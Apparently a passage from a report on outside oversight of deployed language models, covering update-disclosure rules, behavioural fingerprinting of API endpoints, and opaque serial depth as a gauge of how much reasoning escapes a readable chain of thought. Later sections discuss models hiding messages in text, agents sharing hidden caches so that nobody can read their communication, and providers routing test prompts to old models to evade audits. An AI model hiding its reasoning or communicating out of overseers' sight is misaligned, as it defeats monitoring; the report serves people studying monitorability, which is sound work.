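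Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty. Under the capability trigger, the provider would have to fully re-evaluate the system if a change moves a benchmark score past a set threshold, significantly alters how often the model refuses a fixed set of safety requests, or introduces a new dangerous capability. Under the drift trigger, the provider would have to update its documentation if the model's outputs on a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated limit. The component trigger has no threshold, so the provider would have to log any change to a system prompt, classifier, search component, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer within a fixed period.

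The component trigger takes much less work to apply than the capability threshold. A provider knows when it has changed a classifier, so it only has to record the change. To find out whether a change passes the capability threshold, it would first have to run the benchmarks, which is reasonable for new weights but burdensome after every edit to a system prompt.

Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and they leave open which behaviours should count and how to calibrate the thresholds. They also expect providers to tune their systems to the prompts the triggers use while behaviour on other prompts drifts. Changing the prompts regularly, or giving trusted outsiders a private set, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The triggers fit hosted services best, since anyone who downloads an open model can modify it without the developer's knowledge. Providers would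 probably resist the rules, which would cost them money, expose them to audits and limit their freedom to make changes quietly.

Another objection is that too much disclosure can leave users no better informed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) is about expert users who cannot explain why a system now gives a different output for the same input. These users learn over time when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. But a clinician treating an emergency has no time to read update notes, and notices about every change would make the important ones easy to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes above a threshold, and giving people in different roles different information.

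This is a good argument against sending every log entry to every doctor, but a weaker one against keeping the log. The hospital's technical staff could read the full log, rerun their test cases after a relevant change and alert clinicians if the results differed. The provider often can't judge which changes are relevant, because it doesn't know which behaviours a particular hospital relies on. A new image encoder might matter a great deal to a radiology department even if it makes little difference to a law firm.

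Ferrario and Hatherley describe the US Food and Drug Administration's change control plans, in which the maker of an AI-based medical device lists the modifications it expects to make and explains how it will keep the device safe and effective. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have it assessed again if a change that the original assessment did not foresee affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under either approach, users might not learn about a smaller, permitted change that altered the answers they were used to, a criticism Ferrario and Hatherley make of the EU rules.

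### Permission to check

Outsiders also need permission to run tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms are the clearest, forbidding access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses about competing products, which might not cover an independent evaluator but which the scorecard still counts as restrictions.

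At least one company has enforced such a clause. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and according to Abraham and Bucknall, press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, though, so the case does not show how Anthropic would treat a university or a hospital. An unclear clause could still put off researchers who can't risk a legal dispute or losing their account. Some companies that are more open in other respects also forbid benchmarking, including Cohere, which had the highest percentage on the scorecard, and Together AI, the only host with quantization labels.

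Abraham and Bucknall recommend a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, an evaluator might have to disclose its methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The last two conditions would need careful drafting. A strict ban on commercial purposes could exclude some of the people with the best reasons to test, such as the many auditors who work for a fee and hospitals comparing products before a purchase. If notice were required before the test, the provider could recognise the evaluator's requests and send them to a different system from the one that serves everyone else. Requiring notice after the test but before publication would avoid this and still give the provider time to point out errors.

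## How can outsiders detect a change the developer has not announced?

Outsiders can look for an unannounced change by repeatedly sending a service the same prompts and testing whether the outputs have shifted. The record of those outputs is a behavioural fingerprint. Making one requires only ordinary access and terms of service that allow testing, but it has to begin before the change. A hospital that chose its model in May can use this method in October to check for changes since then only if someone recorded the model's outputs at the time.

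### Taking a fingerprint

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe Stability Monitor, a service that most of them develop at Project VAIL. It tests endpoints, each of which is one model at one provider's address. The monitor sends an endpoint a fixed set of prompts with fixed settings and collects several short replies to each, 800 in all, as a baseline. Every few hours it sends the same prompts again and collects new replies.

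The software compares the two sets by turning each reply into a list of numbers and measuring how far apart the lists are. For each prompt, it doubles the average distance between old and new replies, then subtracts the average distance among the old ones and the average distance among the new ones. The result should be close to zero if nothing has changed. If, to use invented numbers, the average distance is 1.0 among the old replies, 1.0 among the new ones, and 1.3 between old and new, the result is 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6. The monitor adds up the results for all the prompts.

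Some distance between the old and new replies would arise by chance, and a permutation test shows how much. The software pools the replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance between the groups. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If 4 of 1,000 splits do, the p-value is 0.004, which means a distance that large would be rare if both sets of replies came from the same distribution.

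The tester must then decide when to raise an alarm. The simplest rule is to raise one whenever the p-value falls below a fixed number, such as 1%. Stability Monitor instead adds up the evidence from every test since the baseline. When the total passes a set limit, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tried this hourly on models they ran themselves. They switched to another model family, a newer version, different serving software and a quantized copy, and the monitor detected each change on the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

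### Why an unchanged model gives different numbers

Fingerprinting is much harder because an unchanged model doesn't always give the same output to the same prompt. Part of the variation comes from the temperature setting. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but the probabilities still vary slightly between identical requests.

Services that reveal these probabilities usually report their natural logarithms, called log probabilities or logprobs. A token with a probability of 50% has a logprob of about −0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a logprob of about −4.6.

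The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a sum can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. But rounding alone can't explain the variation, since a computer that repeats the same steps in the same order gets the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this by repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, with identical results.

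The order changes because of other customers' requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and its size depends on how busy the service is. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chip divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. So the same request can produce slightly different numbers depending on which requests arrive with it. According to the lab's post, which Willison quotes, this varying load is the main reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent results.

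These tiny differences can change which token the model produces when two candidates are almost equally probable, and every later token then depends on the changed text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the number and type of chips and the batch size, even though the software always chose the most probable token. The same effect could have caused some or all of the changed answers when the Seoul researchers repeated their X-ray cases.

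A tester therefore has to treat each output and logprob as a draw from a distribution. One changed answer proves little, so the tester needs to check whether the whole distribution has moved.

### From benchmarks to equality tests

Early studies compared test scores, as Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Leshin and colleagues credit them with showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. The study gave outsiders a reason to monitor models, but it did not test for unannounced updates. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out that it compared explicitly different versions and that its approach takes thousands of queries. A later project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day,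 which cost $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of outputs directly instead of comparing their scores. The test counts the positions at which two replies have the same character or token. It adds the average count for pairs within one sample to the average for pairs within the other, then subtracts twice the average for pairs with one reply from each sample. A large result means that replies from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other source. The test needs no answer key, so it works for essays and summaries as well as multiple-choice questions.

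In trials with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, a mild change that many hosts make routinely.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models for comparison. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. They flagged eleven, whereas a 1% false-alarm rate would produce fewer than one on average if all 31 were faithful copies. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together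 AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says the researchers did not share the work with any of the providers before publication.

Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost adds up with hourly checks on hundreds of endpoints. With a closed model, outsiders can also only compare the service with its earlier behavior.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

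Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost by looking at logprobs instead of text. They send the single letter "x" as a prompt and ask for one token in reply. Some services also return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens, which give far more information than the token alone.

The tester repeats the request, say 10 times in each of two periods, and averages the logprob of each token within each period. The test statistic, S, is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

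S = (1/n) × Σ |average logprob of token i in the first period − average logprob of token i in the second|

n is the number of different tokens seen in either period. If a token is missing from a reply's list, the tester gives it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then gives the p-value. In an invented example, three tokens have average logprobs of −0.50, −1.40 and −3.00 in May and −0.56, −1.31 and −3.15 in June, so S is (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.15)/3 = 0.10. Whether 0.10 is large depends on how much the averages usually vary.

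To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some versions (trained them a little further) on 1 to 512 example conversations. In others, they deleted anywhere from about a thousandth of the weights to all of them, or added random noise. They also used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains a small add-on to the weights. While testing, they mixed in unrelated requests to imitate the noise of a busy server.

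The results are given as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen test of a changed model gives a higher statistic than a randomly chosen test of an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5. Log-probability tracking averaged 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the method of Gao and colleagues. It was good at detecting the deletion of a thousandth of the weights, whereas the older equality test needed about half of them to be deleted. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect, probably because it changes the weights so little. In one model, a single LoRA step changed them about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

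A tester still has to measure the rates of false alarms and missed changes at the chosen threshold, because an AUC does not give them. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling every hour for a year costs $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $146 with the older equality test and $332 with the algebra questions.

The researchers then sampled 189 live endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of the changes affected models with open weights. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not abruptly change the weights of those models, because the sampling would probably have detected it.

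Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also works only when providers return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, only 164 of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach returned them.

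### Prompts on the border

The same group's next method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs no logprobs. It looks only at the first token of the reply and uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely.

Small updates are easier to detect at low temperature when a model's top two tokens are tied. If two tokens are the only serious candidates and their scores differ by a gap g, a model at temperature T picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). With a gap of zero, each comes up half the time. Suppose an update moves the gap to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises to 50.25%, a change that takes a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of samples is enough. If the gap had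 been 1 from the start, the first token would have come up practically every time at that lower temperature, both before and after the update.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and noise from busy servers create near-ties that behave the same way. To find them, the tester sends many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps the prompts that get more than one answer. The tester then samples each of these 50 times as a reference.

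The simplest form of the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one period but not the other. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, three new samples will all be the same token 2 × (1/2)^3 = 25% of the time, which is too high a false-alarm rate. With ten new samples, it falls to 0.2%. Missed changes are much rarer. If an update leaves only one of the two tokens possible, the test misses the change only if all 50 reference samples were also that token, a chance of one in 2^50.

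The experiments used three samples and five prompts. The researchers measured how much each token's share had changed and averaged this across the prompts. On nine models with up to 9 billion weights, this method reached an AUC of 0.9. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tests would cost $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the best earlier method that uses only text, which reached 0.88. For a model fine-tuned on one example, the AUC was 0.87.

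Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 endpoints, covering 78 models, and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the result is a weaker guide to the most expensive models. The method failed on two endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, which contained the first token.

They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. This time they had some confirmation, because Together AI reported in its public changelog for 29 January 2026 that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The method had detected the switch from the first token alone.

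### False alarms over a year

Suppose a hospital tests one endpoint every day for a year, and the provider changes nothing. At a 1% threshold, each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the hospital should expect 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alarms over the year. If the tests are independent, the chance of having none is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%.

The hospital could use a stricter threshold of 0.1%, or it could keep the 1% threshold, repeat the test with fresh samples after each alarm, and act only if the second test also raises an alarm. Both options make real changes harder to catch. The table below uses invented detection rates for one such change, 80% at the 1% threshold and 60% at 0.1%.

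| Rule | False alarms expected in a year | Chance of at least one | Change caught on the first day | Change caught within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% threshold | 3.65 | 97% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.1% threshold | 0.37 | 31% | 60% | 94% |
| 1% threshold, confirmed by a repeat | 0.04 | 4% | 64% | 95% |

Repeating the test is the better choice here. It adds only three or four tests a year when nothing has changed, and the hospital has a new chance every day to catch a lasting change. The hospital could easily miss a change that lasted one afternoon.

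Real tests are less independent than this. If the baseline happened to be unusual, every later test against it would be skewed and false alarms would come in clusters. A repeat five minutes later might reach the same busy servers, so waiting a few hours or using a new baseline would be wiser.

False alarms increase with the number of tests. Hourly tests of 189 endpoints at a 1% threshold would produce about 16,600 a year. This helps explain why Chauvin and colleagues, in their 2025 study, counted a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They must have missed smaller changes as a result. They could also have missed gradual drift, because they compared each day's samples with the previous day's. Comparing samples with a fixed baseline would eventually reveal such drift.

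### What an alarm leaves open

Even a correct alarm shows only that the outputs have changed. In December 2025, Stability Monitor recorded a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The weights might have been the same. Chauvin and colleagues saw the tokens change on another host, Chutes, while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

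The size of a shift isn't a reliable guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their scores on a programming test, and the distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the score differences. Outsiders can get closer to what matters by fingerprinting the behaviour that customers rely on. For example, *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar test to which tools an agent chooses.

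A narrow change can go completely undetected. The reply to the test prompt "x" would stay the same if a provider added a classifier that blocks questions about drug doses, or a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a certain phrase appears. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep sending them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think getting caught doing this would hurt a provider's reputation more than the update itself would, but someone would first have to discover it.

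Some providers may obstruct the tests unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This made the one-token test more expensive on OpenRouter.

### Anthropic's faults in 2025

Three faults in how Anthropic served its Claude models are a real case to compare with these methods. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that on 5 August the company began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two faults, from late August, sometimes produced wrong tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

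Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Fingerprints can help in such cases because they detect a change in the output even if the final answer is still correct.

But a fingerprint might not have caught the fault early. If requests were misrouted at random, an outsider who sent one an hour would have had only an 18% chance of hitting a wrong server at least once in a day at the initial rate. A fingerprint of 800 requests would have included about 6 misrouted ones at the start, which is probably too few to notice. At the peak it would have included about 128, which might well have triggered an alarm if the wrong servers gave different answers to the test prompts. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up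 requests tended to go to the same server, so a user in a long conversation could have had a much worse experience than separate test requests would suggest.

An alarm would not have shown whether the change was deliberate, because a bug and a deliberate attempt to save resources can look the same from outside. Anthropic states that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load, and that bugs alone caused the problems. A promise to announce every known change would not have been enough either, because for weeks Anthropic didn't know that anything was wrong. The repairs could also have set off alarms, since Anthropic warned that its corrected method for picking tokens might produce slightly different results.

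### What developers could disclose

Providers would help most by returning logprobs, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. This carries a security risk, because Chauvin and colleagues cite research that used logprobs to recover hidden prompts and extract details of a model's size and final layer. A provider could reduce the risk by returning only the top five logprobs, as Azure and Fireworks do, and only for the first token of a reply.

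A developer could also publish reference outputs for each snapshot: a few hundred prompts, many sampled replies to each prompt, and the exact settings used. The hospital could then compare its service in October with the snapshot the developer tested in May, even if the hospital recorded nothing in May. If the developer also fixed and published the random seed, outsiders could check individual tokens against the reference, not just distributions, as in *DiFR* (2025). An independent evaluator should keep some of the prompts private.

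Reference outputs are more useful if the developer also states how much noise to expect. A developer can run one snapshot repeatedly on its normal hardware, at quiet and busy times, and report how much the logprobs vary. Outsiders could then set a sensible threshold without first collecting weeks of data. The drift trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose would need a similar figure to calibrate its limit. The disclosure should be fairly coarse, because *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) warns that attackers might use this kind of noise to infer a provider's hardware, batch sizes or load.

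Providers could remove much of the noise by making the calculation independent of the batch. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that repeated runs then gave the same answer every time, but that one task took 42 seconds instead of 26. Few providers would accept that slowdown for all their traffic. They might offer batch independence as a paid setting, though a test with the setting on would reveal less about the service received by customers who leave it off.

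A provider's dated change log would help outsiders interpret a failed test if it also covered infrastructure changes, such as new hardware, new serving software or different routing. When complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August, even Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's change in traffic routing. If a public log had listed that change, a customer whose test had just failed could have asked about routing first.

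## How much reasoning can a model do without writing it down?

A standard language model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step reasoning before it has to write something down. The limit comes from the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), so a developer can calculate it before training. A new architecture can raise the limit enormously. A behavioural fingerprint can't show how much hidden calculation went into a model's outputs.

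### Why long reasoning ends up in the text

Some calculations can be split among many people working at the same time. To add 1,024 numbers, 512 people can each add a pair, then 256 people can add pairs of the results, and so on until they reach the total after 10 rounds. Other calculations have to be done in order. Nobody can work out the thirtieth move of a chess game without knowing the position after the twenty-ninth. Computer scientists call the first kind of calculation parallel and the second kind serial.

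The transformer, the design behind most current language models, does a huge amount of parallel work in one forward pass but only a little serial work. Each layer passes activations up to the next and can look up results stored at the same level for earlier tokens (the KV cache), but nothing moves back down. The leading models have around 100 layers, according to *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Once an intermediate result reaches the top layer, the model can work on it further only by writing it out as a token and reading that token back in at the bottom.

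In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that a transformer must put some of its reasoning into text when a task needs enough serial work, because the chain of thought is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. Complexity theory offers some support. Under conjectures that most experts believe but nobody has proved, calculations with few serial steps cannot solve certain problems that longer ones solve easily, including a general form of planning. The argument doesn't cover easy problems, which a model can solve without writing anything, and it doesn't guarantee that the text will accurately report the model's reasoning.

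Two kinds of design reduce a model's need to write its reasoning down. A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces each token. With 32 layers run twice, it does as many steps as a model with 64 layers run once, while storing half the weights. A latent-reasoning model, such as Meta's experimental system COCONUT, feeds the activations from its top layer back into the bottom one without turning them into text. COCONUT's intermediate results are long lists of numbers, which researchers cannot yet read reliably. A latent-reasoning model could go on for thousands of steps this way, while a looped model still has to produce a token after a set number of loops.

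### Counting the steps

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can do without passing through an interpretable step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it using circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory. They break the network into simple operations on one or two numbers each, then count the operations on the longest path from input to output. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers disagree about what a layer is, and some would count the operations that rescale activations as separate layers.

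The smallest example is a network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four numbers each, and outputs one number. In the first layer, the network multiplies the input by four weights at once (1 step) and applies a simple function to all four results (1 step). In the second layer, it multiplies (1 step), adds four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). The output takes another multiplication (1 step) and another sum of four (2 steps). The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

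Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, where log₂ n is the number of times n must be halved to reach 1. This is why a very wide network need not be very deep.

Strictly, the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, leaving out absurdly large circuits such as a table of every possible answer. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical for a real network. But any circuit that works gives an upper bound, which may be too high and can never be too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models, first by hand and then with a program:

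| Model | Bound by hand | Bound from the program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program's bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts that a person would spot. But it runs in a few seconds, while a careful hand calculation can take several hours. It works from the code that defines the network and doesn't need the trained weights. Google DeepMind has published the program, so anyone can repeat the calculation for an open model, though users have to add a formula for any operation it doesn't recognise.

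The result depends heavily on which steps count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user but suggest two ways to make it. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they see at that step. The other is to ask what the developer trained the step to do. If training pushed it to imitate human writing, people have some reason to expect they can read it.

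### Which steps count as readable?

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2026) turns the second suggestion into a rule. Under this version, called NLS depth, only steps "rooted" in natural language break the hidden chain.

A step counts as rooted only if it starts from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to imitate human material such as text, code, images and audio. The developer must also not add outputs that have no human meaning afterwards. Abstract chain of thought breaks this second condition by giving the model extra tokens that it can use in any way. Feeding a blend of several tokens back into the model also breaks it.

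The developer also may not retrain the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. Otherwise, a developer could train one network to encode activations as long passages of ordinary words and another to decode them. The passages might look like English, but the model would be using them to carry numbers.

Sheffield and colleagues also state a condition that mostly follows from the others. During training, software traces the effect of each weight backwards through the layers to work out how to adjust it. The condition is that this tracing stops at each token the model picks, as it does in ordinary language models. If it continued through the token, training could reshape the model's tokens into whatever was most useful to later layers, whether or not a person could follow them.

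Ordinary reinforcement learning does not affect a step's status, even if the chain of thought becomes garbled. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because nobody can know before training how readable the text will be. A company can work out NLS depth from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned settings, while it can still easily change its plans.

The measure applies to a whole system, not just one forward pass. A model that reasons, summarises its notes and messages other models only in text has the depth of a single pass, however long it runs. If it saves activations in memory and reads them later, the hidden chain continues through that memory. Google's DiffusionGemma also has a high NLS depth, because it carries hidden numbers from one draft of its text to the next.

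### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width (activations per token) and S is the context length, the number of tokens the model can take into account. Most of the depth comes from six large sums that each layer does one after another. Three are over the width, and one is over a wider internal stage, usually 4d, which takes 2 more steps than a sum over d. Another is over a slice of about 128 numbers, which takes 7 steps, and one is over the context. Smaller operations add about 8 steps, and 2 + 7 + 8 gives the 17.

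A hypothetical model has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2^13) and a context length of 131,072 (2^17). Each layer takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, so the whole model takes 60 × 86 = 5,160 steps.

| Design | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| One pass through the 60 layers per token | 5,160 |
| All layers looped twice | 10,320 |
| All layers looped four times | 20,640 |
| 1,000 latent steps with no text in between | 5,160,000 |

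Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. The hypothetical model passes 17,000 at its fourth loop and would reach about 300 times that depth with 1,000 latent steps. NLS depth therefore clearly separates extended latent reasoning from today's models, but a looped model can fall on either side of 17,000.

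A second loop through all of a transformer's layers would double its depth at once. Making an ordinary transformer bigger has much less effect. Doubling the width of the hypothetical model would add 240 steps, less than 5%, and doubling its context length would add only 60. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

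The number of loops is not always enough to calculate a model's depth. In one proposed variant, all the loops share the same KV cache, so the first loop on a new token can read what the last loop stored for the previous token. A hidden chain can then run through the entire text, growing longer with every token. An outsider who knew only that a model used two loops might calculate a depth of 10,320 when the correct figure was in the millions.

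A depth figure also means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated. Sheffield and colleagues calculated a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, and the approximation gives nearly the same answer, 26 × 76 = 1,976. Google DeepMind's hand calculation for the same model came to 4,490, more than twice as much. Sheffield and colleagues let one step apply any function to a pair of 32-bit values, so they can merge operations that Google DeepMind counts separately. Both bounds are valid, but if two companies used these different methods on equally deep models, readers would wrongly conclude that one model was much deeper.

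### What depth leaves out

A model's reasoning can be hard to follow even if its depth is low. Training could turn its chain of thought into private shorthand, or into neat English unrelated to how it reached its answer, without changing its NLS depth. Models can also pick up habits from other models' outputs, and Sheffield and colleagues worry that a shallow model trained on a deep one's writing could learn skills it would not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its text. They want companies to disclose any training on the output of a model with high depth.

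NLS depth can also overstate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because every layer twice runs a repetitive procedure for rescaling a small table of numbers. Each run adds about 100 steps, so the 61 layers add about 2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200. But each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contain any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Without these procedures, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter. Kimi-K3's depth is high for a different reason: it uses a kind of attention that carries a hidden state from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues consider that a modest but real reason for concern.

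Communication between models is a more serious gap. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that if many agents working on a task together pass one another parts of their KV caches instead of written messages, they could communicate in a way nobody can read while adding only a little to the depth. A developer would have to disclose separately whether its agents share caches or hidden memories. Sheffield and colleagues also suggest reporting the largest amount of computation that any group of models does without exchanging text. This figure would rise sharply if a company connected a thousand agents through their activations.

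Nobody has established how much depth is dangerous. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, collects very different views. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger once proposed that a model still reasons mainly in text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. By his count, GPT-3 used about 400 per pass, so the limit would allow a model like it to loop 250 times. Geoffrey Irving, after asking specialists in circuit complexity, argues that a bound on depth provides real assurance only if it is very low, and that a bound in the hundreds is "fake". The essay's author takes him to mean hundreds of layers. If Irving is right, theory provides little assurance even about many ordinary models, and depth is more useful for comparing designs than for certifying one as safe.

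### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped design in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a few days later. In the Fortune article *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) wrote that the technique applied to part of the model. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

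Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The statement neither confirms nor denies that Astra uses loops. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. In October, *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, stated as fact that OpenAI had changed its architecture to let models think for longer before each token. Sheffield and colleagues write only that Astra may use a looped transformer. It was also reported that OpenAI had deliberately made the model's reasoning less visible to gain capability, but the company had not confirmed this either when TNW (2026) covered the report on 5 September.

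If Pachocki's figure is right and he counted the hidden steps between tokens, outsiders can rule out the most alarming possibility, a model that takes 1,000 latent steps between tokens. Such a model would be hundreds of times deeper than GPT-4, not twice as deep. For now his statement is an assertion without supporting evidence, but it is specific and dated, and three of his colleagues made similar statements.

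OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't turn the comparison between Astra's depth and GPT-4's into a number. Even the ratio is uncertain, since a factor of two could mean anything from half GPT-4's depth to double it. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so it is a poor reference point for people who want to know what changed between Astra and the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that those models were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, which would amount to about three and a half to five and a half years of growth at the rate they project.

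Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, raised another problem at the time. The statement would still be true if OpenAI had built Astra with adjustable depth, set it low, and could easily increase it. He asked whether OpenAI could run the model at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether doing so would make it perform much better. He also asked whether Astra was much better than earlier models at reasoning without writing.

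A model that loops its layers is probably no harder to monitor than an unlooped model of the same depth. The LessWrong essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites this view, comparing 32 layers run twice with 64 run once, and its author agrees. The author still worries more about loops, because extra layers add computation throughout training, whereas a developer could train with few loops and add more later. An experimental model called Huginn has run with as many as 64 loops. But the essay's research survey suggests that high loop counts may not be worthwhile in larger models. The largest looped model it lists, with 20 billion weights, uses only two loops. The survey is weak evidence, because the author had an AI model write it and had not read most of the papers it covers.

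Several of the experts whom Kahn interviewed or quoted worried less about Astra itself than that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read how a model reasoned. Regular depth figures from every company would show whether this was happening, which an accurate figure for Astra alone would not.

OpenAI found in tests that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause. Pachocki agrees that monitoring is becoming less reliable but attributes this to causes other than architecture. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without knowing how deep the earlier models were.

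### Reporting depth without publishing the design

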